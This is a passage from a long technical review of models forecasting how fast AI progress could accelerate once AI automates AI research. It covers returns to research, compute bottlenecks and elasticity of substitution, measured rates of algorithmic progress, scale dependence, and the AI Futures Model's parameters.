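Most of the evidence for the **initial speedup** consists of estimates from 5x to 417x, taken from the same surveys and breakdowns that informed the AI 2027 multipliers. Davidson and Houlden add a calculation from the growth equation. Thirty times as many researchers make progress 30^0.3, or 2.8, times as fast. Thinking 30 times as fast avoids the penalty for working in parallel, so it speeds progress up by a further factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Multiplying the two gives 15x, but they chose a lower median, 8x, because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements.

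**Returns.** The starting point is an estimate for computer vision, which they then adjust five times:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (computer vision) | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and other gains after the main training run | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for algorithms suited to ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
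| Returns fall before AI takes over research | 1.2 |

The cut in r from 4 to 3 looks too small. The model gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so if both grew equally fast in the past, removing the growth in compute should halve r. With the later adjustments kept in proportion, the table's final value for r would be about 0.8, and progress would slow from the start. Davidson and Houlden defend the smaller cut by arguing that the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, and that rising compute hasn't let researchers run more of them.

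**Distance to the cap.** Like one of *GATE*'s arguments, the estimate starts from the roughly 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime's learning. If the first AI that can do all AI research takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, software can improve by 4 OOM before AI learns as efficiently as a person. Davidson and Houlden allow 2 to 6, and then list ways to do better than human learning:

| Source of improvement | Gain |
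|---|---|
| Far more data for a network the size of the brain | 10x to 100,000x |
| Only relevant data | 3x to 10x |
| Better-quality data | 3x to 300x |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3x to 100x |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3x to 10x |
| A better learning algorithm | 3x to 30x |
| Direct communication between copies | 3x to 10x |

These multiply to between 4 and 14 OOM. They lower the top of the range to 10, partly because some gains may overlap, which gives 6 to 16 OOM in total. Every entry is a guess, and each assumes that its source contributes something. The largest historical gain they cite is 2 OOM over three years, for reproducing GPT-2. Their cap measures progress "up" instead of "down", so it isn't directly comparable with *GATE*'s.

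### One run of the model

With the median values, the simulation goes like this:

1. Software had been doubling every three months. An 8x speedup cuts that to 11 days.
2. Effective compute has recently grown about 10x a year, so a cap 11 OOM away leaves room for 11 years of AI progress at the recent pace. The model attributes half of that pace to software. Software alone therefore needs 22 years' worth of its own progress, or 88 doublings, to reach the cap.
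3. Each doubling changes the next doubling time by a factor of 2^(p × (1/r − 1)). At first this is 2^(−0.05), so the second doubling takes about 3% less time.
4. Each doubling also lowers r by 1/88 of its starting value. After 15 doublings, a little under five months in, r falls below 1. Software progress peaks there, at nearly 11 times its recent pace.
5. By the end of the first year, software has doubled about 35 times. That is nearly nine years of software progress, or 4.4 years of overall AI progress.
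6. In the second year it doubles only about 11 more times, worth 1.4 years of overall progress.

Changing one parameter at a time, under the same rules, gives:

| Change | Years of AI progress in the first year |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4 |
| Initial speedup of 2x or 32x | 1.1 or 6.7 |
| r of 0.6 or 2.4 | 1.5 or 10 |
| Cap 6 or 16 OOM away | 3.4 or 5.2 |
| p of 0.15 or 0.6 | 4.3 or 4.5 |

Doubling the initial speedup makes everything happen in half the time. Whether progress then accelerates depends on r, and how sharply it accelerates depends on both r and p. The cap limits how large the acceleration can get and fixes the total that software can ever contribute, but it has a modest effect on the first year.

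Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn from their ranges:

| Progress at the recent pace | Compressed into a year or less | Compressed into four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Three years of progress is a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute. Ten years of progress is impossible in any run where the cap is less than 10 orders of magnitude away, so the 18% figure depends heavily on the cap, which is the least certain parameter. The authors would trust these figures to one significant digit at most. They estimate about a 20% chance that takeoff is faster than in the median AI 2027 forecast.

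They also assumed that AI companies use part of each software gain to shorten training runs, since new models have to be trained faster as progress speeds up. This hardly changed the results. A version in which AI speeds up research gradually over five years raised the chance of ten years of progress in one to 32%, but that version also assumed a higher r and a more distant cap.

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 METR survey on whether growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert gave that a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Unlike the 57% estimate, those figures account for the chance that AI won't have taken over research by then.

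### Can AI labour replace experiment compute?

The Forethought model sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute at 1. Sceptics think it is lower, because once AI has made the best possible use of the available chips, further labour adds little. An elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on the speed of progress. With equal weights on labour and compute, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ) times today's speed:

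| ρ | Elasticity | Maximum speedup |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2x |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32x |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,000x |
| 0 | 1 | No ceiling |

In its version of the objection, Epoch AI used an elasticity of 0.7, estimated for labour and capital in US manufacturing, and concluded that a software-only acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

The equal weights overstate labour's share. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. A labour weight of one third lowers the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32x to under 8x.

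Davidson replied to the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He thinks estimates of the elasticity of substitution from manufacturing are a poor guide, because the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two in that data, whereas AI would change it by orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Long-run estimates tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because companies eventually find ways of working that suit the new mix of inputs, and fast-thinking AI might find them in weeks. He adds that AI companies have several routes to progress and can choose whichever needs the least compute.

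He also finds the ceilings implausibly low. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, he rejects a maximum below 10x and doubts one below 30x, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. These conversations add little independent support, because the estimate of the initial speedup comes from much the same kind of conversation.

Davidson says the choice of ρ within that range matters little until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. That is roughly right for the speed of progress but not for whether progress accelerates. With 900 times as much labour, research input rises 30-fold at ρ = 0 and 10-fold at ρ = −0.2. But at ρ = −0.2, another 1% of labour adds only 0.2% to research input, compared with 0.5% at ρ = 0, which would cut the median r from 1.2 to 0.5. At ρ = −0.1, r would be about 0.8. Much of Davidson's preferred range therefore implies that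 progress starts slowing as soon as AI takes over research.

His best argument is that compute may be the wrong measure of experimental input. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. If those experiments are what matter, both inputs grow with software, and the full returns of 2.4 apply whatever the value of ρ. If researchers instead need experiments close in size to the largest training run, better algorithms don't help, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and the training run by the same factor.

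Davidson doubts that researchers need such large experiments. Training runs have grown so much faster than the world's supply of chips that the number of near-frontier experiments those chips could run fell over the past decade, but algorithmic progress didn't slow. This is decent evidence, although the number of researchers grew over the same period. His argument is also in tension with the estimate of r, in which he and Houlden justified a small deduction for compute by treating near-frontier experiments as the most important kind.

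Overall, Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute rises by at least 5 orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware.

### What company data say about the bottleneck

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to answer the question in their title, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by examining how AI companies had divided their research budgets. Their data cover 27 company-years from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee.

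The simpler specification regresses the ratio of research compute to staff on the ratio of wages to the price of compute. The coefficient, 2.58, is the estimated elasticity of substitution. An estimate this far above 1 implies that AI labour could readily replace compute.

The other specification replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as the price of a FLOP fell. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

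The data support opposite conclusions, depending on which kind of experiment matters. The large elasticity fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe the 0.89 result as qualitatively similar, but it is below 1, unlike the original estimate.

The near-zero estimate has a worse problem, which is that Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The ratio itself is in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the elasticity, but Whitfill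 and Wu acknowledge that their estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed over time.

Plentiful labour and small experiments might still not be enough. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(S, T) × T, where T is training compute. Once S exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until training runs get bigger. AI may also be able to improve only some algorithms. If two necessary processes use the same amount of computation and AI reduces one's use to zero, total computation only halves. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to produce growth spurts that fade.

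### Efficiency and capability as separate requirements

For research as a whole, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops the standard growth equation's assumption that enough mediocre researchers can always replace a brilliant one. It models research as many tasks. AI progress increases both the share of these tasks that AI can do, which Tadepalli calls capability, and the work AI gets from each unit of compute on tasks it can already do, which he calls efficiency. People always keep some tasks, but their share shrinks towards zero.

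With chips and staff fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if the returns to research exceed 1 for both efficiency and capability. If efficiency improves quickly but capability doesn't, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of progress. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns as the ratio of two growth rates. The compute needed for a fixed level of performance has been falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, an estimate based mainly on the cost of running models. Staff at leading AI companies has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The ratio is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

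He estimates capability returns from METR's time horizons and the distribution of human completion times across METR's tasks. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work, which gives returns of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. METR's tasks are not a sample of AI research, so this estimate is probably the less reliable of the two, but it is also further above 1.

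Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He doesn't treat this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the input ranges only span the published evidence. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all five other inputs together.

The model leaves out experiment compute, and the result is close enough to the threshold for this to matter. If experiment compute made up half of research input and grew about 3.3x a year, like the total supply of AI chips, the efficiency returns would be about 0.9.

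### Feedback through chips and the economy

AI could speed up other fields besides software research. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes feedback through software from feedback through chip technology and chip production. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines feedback of this kind in a model of several research sectors that help one another. In the model, higher economic output also pays for more research, and growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback is strong enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

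Cunningham and colleagues explain that the test uses a matrix recording how strongly each input to progress speeds up the growth of every other input. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the feedback loops, is above 1.

A simplified case with only two sectors shows why r for software can be below 1. Let H be the efficiency of chips, and suppose that AI labour is proportional to S × H, because better software and better chips both let a company run more AI researchers. AI does a fraction f of the research in each sector, and AI and human work combine with an elasticity of 1. Then:

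growth rate of S = θ_S × (S × H)^(f_S × λ_S) × S^(−φ_S)

growth rate of H = θ_H × (S × H)^(f_H × λ_H) × H^(−φ_H)

Growth accelerates if:

f_S × r_S + f_H × r_H > 1

If AI does all software research and r for software is 0.8, progress slows on fixed hardware. But every software gain also adds AI labour to chip research, and the better chips then run more AI software researchers. Jones's figures imply an r of about 5 for chips, so automating 5% of chip research adds 0.25, raising the total to 1.05.

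That example doesn't use the paper's own calibration, but the main simulation gives a broadly similar result. With parameters based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity, meaning infinite growth in the equations, within six years. Davidson and colleagues find that this result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

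The economic loop can also work without algorithmic progress, because extra output can pay for more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that this already happens within AI companies, which can buy more chips as their revenue grows.

The two-sector condition ignores the time needed to design and manufacture new chips. It also doesn't measure speed. Acceleration would be very gradual at a total of 1.05, so the six-year result depends on the simulation's growth rates and automation path as well as on passing the threshold.

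## 2024 to 2026: Measured rates and the problem of scale

Most of these models need a starting rate for software progress, and since 2024 the usual choice has been about 3x a year. John Crox used it in the rerun of Davidson's model, and Cunningham and colleagues used it to estimate r. The figure comes mainly from one statistical study of language models. Estimates from other studies range from 2x to 60x a year, partly because the studies measure different things.

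### A time trend in language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. For each one they knew the number of parameters (N), the amount of training text (D) and the loss on a standard text collection. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word. They started from a scaling law, an equation that relates loss to N and D:

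loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants. They then let parameters and data become more useful over time:

effective N = N × e^(a × years)

effective D = D × e^(b × years)

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so software efficiency, S, grows at the rate a + b. The preferred version of the equation gives a halving time of 8.4 months, or 2.7x a year, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months (6.3x to 1.8x a year). Pooling the ten versions that predicted best, out of about 90 tried, gives a similar median but an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which equation to use.

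Newer models were usually also larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of scale. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain, but Ho and colleagues found no gain that large in their data. They warned that the extrapolation ignores how the value of an innovation changes with scale.

The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, later called this clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Ho cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that developers differ by up to 61x in the compute they need for a given capability. The largest gap equals almost four years of progress at 3x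 a year. Over the period the paper covers, shared algorithmic progress came to only 7.5x, while compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold.

### The price of a given score

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of running models rather than the cost of training them. They multiplied the number of tokens (word fragments) a model used on a benchmark by the price per token, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score on graduate-level science questions or competition mathematics fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

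Part of that fall came from competition between sellers and from cheaper hardware. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host and should therefore sell at close to cost. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, about 1.3x a year, which left about 3x a year for algorithms. The estimate for the science questions is 3.22x, for which Tadepalli gives a 90% interval of 1.54x to 6.75x.

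The rate depends heavily on the target score. Before these corrections, the cost of reaching the highest band of science scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for the lowest band.

The price-based rate's agreement with the 2024 study is only partly reassuring, because prices can fall through distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Distillation gives a developer a model that is cheaper to run, but it doesn't make the larger model any cheaper to train. The price-based rate is therefore better evidence of how many AI researchers a company could run on its chips than of how capable a model it could train.

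### Catching up with an existing model

The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing model falls. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a trend line to them. Across these trend lines, the compute needed fell by a median of 16x a year and a weighted average of about 60x. Scher's overall estimate is 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

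One critic objected that the trend started from inefficient models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 probably used huge amounts of compute to make up for weaker algorithms, so later models that matched them would look very efficient. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The critic conceded that these models were not the main cause. Part of the problem remains because the leading companies publish little about their training compute. OpenAI's o1 may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, which would have made the trend less steep.

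The individual lines are also erratic. Epoch AI notes that one implies progress of 30,000x a year. Newer models also often compute for longer when they answer, and the estimate doesn't count that extra computation.

Most forecasts are about when AI will reach a new level, so they should use the rate of progress at the frontier. Even a perfect measure of how quickly developers catch up to existing models would be the wrong rate. Suppose the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP. With distillation, another developer might match the resulting model using 10²⁴ FLOP. But distillation wouldn't help anyone use a second 10²⁵ FLOP to train something better, because there would be no stronger model to learn from.

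| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining a model to a given loss | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a model with a given benchmark score | About 3x | 1.5x to 6.8x |
| MIRI | Training a model to match an existing score | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x |
| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | About 10x | 2x to 50x |

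The last row is Ho's best guess from February 2026. It is higher than the 2024 figure mainly because it includes post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. Ho admits the guess might be different on another day.

Other 2026 publications use lower rates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2x to 6x a year, close to the interval from the 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* multiplies 3x for algorithms by 2.5x for spending and 1.5x for hardware, and rounds the result down to 10x a year. Multiplying the rates treats algorithmic progress as independent of the amount of compute.

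### Which innovations mattered, and at what scale

Hans Gundlach also led *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which tried to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. The researchers swapped older components into a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. They tested activation functions, ways of encoding word order, normalization methods, learning-rate schedules and optimizers. Most of the newer components each reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than two.

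They also compared the Transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language network before 2017. Together, all the changes from an LSTM to a modern Transformer saved 7.9x at small scale. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7x, so a forecaster who multiplies published gains will overestimate progress. Adding rough estimates from other papers for mixture-of-experts designs (2x), better data (3x) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6x) brings the total to about 76x, which is still 290 times too small.

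The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, with the LSTMs reaching about 20 million parameters and the Transformers 29 million. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9x at about 10¹⁵ FLOP to 29x in the larger comparisons. Extrapolating to 2017 training budgets gives about 77x. A Transformer with four of its newer components removed scaled almost as well as a modern one, so those components seem to save about the same proportion of compute at any size.

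A second scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. Influential advice from 2020 led developers to train models that were too large for their data, and DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study corrected it in 2022. The mistake reduced efficiency only slightly at the scales the original advice was based on, but more in larger runs.

At 2023 budgets of about 10²² FLOP, the reconstruction looks like this:

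| Change | Saving | Share of total, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7x | 16% |
| Changes that save the same proportion at any scale | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 100% |

Changes whose benefit grows with compute account for 88% of the total, but some of their gain remains at small scale, where a Transformer still beats an LSTM. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the researchers estimate total progress at perhaps 20x, which is a little over a third of the 3,360x in orders of magnitude.

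The total is equivalent to 2.1x a year and is 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate. Better data or innovations the researchers didn't test could explain the difference. So could a small error in the LSTM's scaling curve, because the calculation extends that curve by about five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, and a well-tuned LSTM might scale better. The study stops in 2023 and leaves out post-training, so it doesn't measure how much of more recent progress depends on scale.

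### Two scaling curves with different slopes

Suppose an old and a new method both follow a curve of this form, where C is training compute:

avoidable loss = constant × C^(−slope)

The old method has a slope of 0.06 and the new one a slope of 0.08. With 10¹⁸ FLOP, the old method does as well as the new one does with a third as much. The saving from switching is then:

saving = 3 × (C/10¹⁸)^(1 − 0.06/0.08) = 3 × (C/10¹⁸)^0.25

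Here C is the compute that the old method uses.

| Old method (FLOP) | New method, for the same loss (FLOP) | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.05 × 10¹⁶ | 0.95x |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁷ | 3x |
| 10²⁰ | 1.05 × 10¹⁹ | 9.5x |
| 10²² | 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 30x |

From the second row to the last, the new method's compute rises a thousandfold and the saving tenfold, so the saving grows as the cube root of the compute developers actually use.

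If every developer adopts the new method, nobody improves it, and training compute grows 4x a year, then software efficiency rises by the cube root of 4, or about 1.6x a year, relative to the old method but stays constant relative to the new one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a real example. The efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers improves by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't improve when measured against an ordinary Transformer, because its advantage over the ordinary Transformer is twofold at every size.

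To make the example more realistic, add new inventions that improve efficiency by 1.5x a year at every scale. While compute grows 4x a year, a forecaster would measure software progress of 1.5 × 1.6, or about 2.4x a year. Most models would then multiply physical compute by a single S that keeps growing at that rate. The table shows what happens if growth in compute changes:

| Growth in training compute | Actual software progress | Actual growth in effective compute | Forecast with a single S |
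|---|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | 2.4x | 9.5x | 9.5x |
| 2x a year | 1.9x | 3.8x | 4.8x |
| None | 1.5x | 1.5x | 2.4x |

The single multiplier works as long as compute keeps growing at its old pace, so a forecaster couldn't detect the problem from past data. After five years with no growth in compute, the forecast of effective compute would be ten times too high. Modeling research as dependent on experiment compute doesn't fix this, because progress in the example slows even if researchers keep inventing things at the same rate.

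### How much of the measured progress is an artefact?

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) uses a similar example to argue that the 8-month halving time is mostly an artefact of scaling up a one-time switch to Transformers. Apart from that switch and the Chinchilla correction, he thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm have increased efficiency by less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. He credits much of the remaining progress to better training data, methods for handling longer inputs, and tuning for particular hardware, which can yield only limited gains. He also thinks distillation explains most of the fall in the price of running models.

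The 2024 method could produce such an artefact. Its preferred equation uses the same exponents for every type of network, so if later models are larger and also have steeper scaling curves, some of the benefit of the steeper curves will look like progress over time. But the dataset has models of different sizes from the same years, which should help to separate the two effects, as a commenter told Byrnes. Ho and colleagues also tried versions that let the exponents vary, and these predicted about as well as the preferred version, so the data don't settle the question.

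Ho accepts much of the criticism. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved 10x a year, the later model should be about a million times as efficient. Ho finds that hard to believe because the two designs are fairly similar. He concludes in the Epoch AI essay that almost all existing estimates were misleading. But he is wary of relying on one set of small experiments, and he points out that AI improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale dependence can't easily explain that improvement, but better data could.

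In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested data and model design separately. They compared the gain from replacing GPT-2's design with that of OLMo 2, a recent open model, to the gain from replacing a 2019 dataset of web pages linked on Reddit with a 2025 dataset filtered by a trained classifier. Better data accounted for most of the improvement, but Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on model design was much less important.

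Progress at a fixed level of performance is the best evidence that not all algorithmic progress depends on scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. Larger training runs can't explain this gain, because the runs were shrinking.

Byrnes discusses the similar case of nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. He guesses that this 600-fold saving breaks down into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from hardware-specific tuning and 8x from better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, his guess implies a 100-fold saving in seven years, or 1.9x a year. Even this lower rate is well above the 1.2x to 1.4x a year that Cotra assumed.

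### Forecasts with fixed compute

Scale dependence matters most for forecasts of a software-only takeoff, because they apply a rate measured while compute was growing quickly to a world in which compute has stopped growing. It also affects r, which Cunningham and colleagues put at 1. The gap between 20x at small scale and 3,360x at 2023 budgets suggests that about 63% of the progress, measured in orders of magnitude, came from larger runs. Research alone would then have produced only 1.5x a year instead of 3x, and r would be about 0.4.

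With Ho's figure of 10x a year, the same correction would lower r from 2.1 to 0.8, which is still below the threshold for acceleration. These figures are only illustrative, since the 63% comes from a period with one very large change in architecture and may not apply to post-training or better data. Ho now thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he did before looking into the evidence. He still gives about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year, which is within Davidson's range of 10% to 40% for a similar outcome.

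Small experiments may also misjudge an innovation. In the worked example, a researcher who tested the new method at 10¹⁶ FLOP would find it slightly worse than the old one and might drop it, although it gives a 30x saving at 10²² FLOP. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Conversely, Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. These errors suggest that AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and extra labour helps least in that case.

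Cunningham and colleagues counter that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing, and so had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed budget. If compute stopped growing, human or AI researchers could start looking for those methods, as academic groups with small budgets already have to some extent. Past data can't show how much they would find. Better data might also get around the limit. Ho suggests that AI could speed up its own progress by building better environments for reinforcement learning, but adds that the gains from data may also depend on scale.

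## December 2025 onward: The AI Futures Model

The two AI 2027 forecasts of April 2025 used different methods, one for progress up to the superhuman coder and the other for progress after it. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both with one model that uses the same equations from today's AI to superintelligence. The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. By November 2026, new evidence had moved the estimate earlier by more than that amount.

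The main milestones include two from the takeoff forecast: superintelligence and the superhuman AI researcher, which now has to match the best human researcher's taste. The other two are new:

- **Automated Coder.** It can replace a company's whole coding staff, but it doesn't have to be as fast or as cheap as the superhuman coder.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI.** It is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

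The Automated Coder and the superhuman AI researcher concern only AI research. The AI Futures Project calls its translation from research ability to general ability very rough.

### From coding to effective compute

In the notation used so far, the core of the model is:

X = [α × (L^0.5)^ρ + (1 − α) × (E^0.65)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

I = T × X

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I

effective compute = training compute × S

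**Coding labour, L,** combines human and AI work on many coding tasks. The share of tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and AI keeps getting more efficient at the tasks it already does. The tasks are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of about a third. Unlimited AI labour on half of them therefore raises coding labour only 2.8-fold, because people still have to do the other half. With 90% of tasks automated, the limit is 32-fold.

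**Experiment throughput, X,** is how much experimental work the company does. It depends on coding labour and experiment compute, E. The exponents of 0.5 and 0.65 reduce the gain from adding more of either input at one time. With ρ at −0.155, the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs is 0.87, so they are slightly worse substitutes than Davidson and Houlden assumed.

**Research taste, T,** is multiplied by throughput to give research effort, I. Doubling taste doubles the value of every experiment, however scarce computation is. AI's taste rises with effective compute. AI replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average across the remaining researchers, human and AI.

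Research effort then raises software efficiency through the usual growth equation. The parallel-effort exponent λ is 1 because the model has already applied the penalties to labour and compute. Higher efficiency and larger training runs increase effective compute, which improves AI's coding and taste, and the loop repeats.

The model limits how good research taste can get, rather than capping S in the growth equation. According to the team, this limit slows takeoff somewhat but usually does not greatly affect the time to superintelligence.

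### The central values

These are Lifland's values from December 2025. Arithmetic supplies the three marked "implied".

| Parameter | Central value |
|---|---|
| Growth of S in 2024 | About 11x a year (implied) |
| Difficulty exponent, φ | 0.315 |
| Speed of progress with unlimited coding labour | About 15x (implied), 90% interval 2x to 201x |
| Speed of progress with a tenth of the experiment compute | About 0.36x (implied) |
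| Doublings of taste per doubling of effective compute | 0.248 |
| Taste of the best researcher relative to the median | 3.7x |

**Software growth.** Lifland estimates that GPT-5 had 10,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, which came out 29 months earlier. That is growth of 1.66 OOM a year. If training compute grew 4x a year, software progress accounted for the other 1.05 OOM, or 11x a year. This is far above the 3x in most other models but close to Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training.

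**Difficulty.** An exponent of 0.315 means that each doubling of cumulative research effort brings about 3.2 doublings of S. As a rough check using growth rates from earlier sections, if experiment compute grows 3.3x a year and staff 2.4x, research effort grows about 1.9x a year after the penalties. In the long run, that would sustain software growth of about 8x a year, not far from 11x.

**Unlimited coding labour.** The ends of the interval appear to be 1 and 200, each with 1 added, which suggests that the spread applies to the gain over today's pace. The median would then be about 15x, and α about 0.34. The estimate relies on judgment because nobody has observed a company with unlimited coders. The interval covers almost every position in the dispute over compute bottlenecks.

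With these values, extra coding labour helps surprisingly little:

| Increase in coding labour | Increase in experiment throughput |
|---|---|
| 10x | 1.5x |
| 100x | 2.0x |
| 10,000x | 3.5x |
| 1 million x | 5.2x |
| Unlimited | 15x |

So in this model, coding automation alone can't produce a very fast takeoff. Most of the acceleration has to come from taste.

The team estimated how quickly AI's research taste improves based on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other metrics. In their central estimate, AI needs about 200 times as much effective compute to go from the median researcher's taste to the best researcher's, which would take 1.4 years at the pace of progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5. An AI with the median researcher's taste raises the company's average taste by about 12%, because it replaces only the researchers with below-median taste. An AI that matches the best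 researcher multiplies the average by 3.4.

The evidence for this parameter is indirect. Progress on other metrics may be a poor guide to progress in choosing experiments, and the model extrapolates far beyond the human range. One commenter pointed out that an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas about 50 times as good, and had no idea whether that was realistic. The team replied that the limit on taste makes growth slower than exponential at that level. A survey with 12 responses suggested that the relationship holds reasonably well within the human range, but it may not hold above it.

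### Setting the requirement for an Automated Coder

The December model uses time horizons only to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The team simulates past progress without AI help to estimate the effective compute behind each horizon METR measured. It then extends this relationship to the horizon it thinks an Automated Coder needs (3 years for Kokotajlo, about 125 years for Lifland). The effective compute at that horizon determines where the coding curve reaches full automation. The curve's current position is set using an estimate of how much AI already helps coders.

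When horizons are plotted against effective compute instead of time, the forecast moves later if chip purchases slow and earlier if AI helps with research. One commenter doubted that this was an improvement, because a straight line over time fits Moore's law up to 2010 slightly better than one over cumulative investment. Another replied that Nagy and colleagues (2013) had compared models across 62 technologies and found that those based on time and those based on cumulative production performed almost equally well, with cumulative production slightly ahead. The first commenter accepted that a huge change in investment would break a trend, so a moderate change should presumably bend it.

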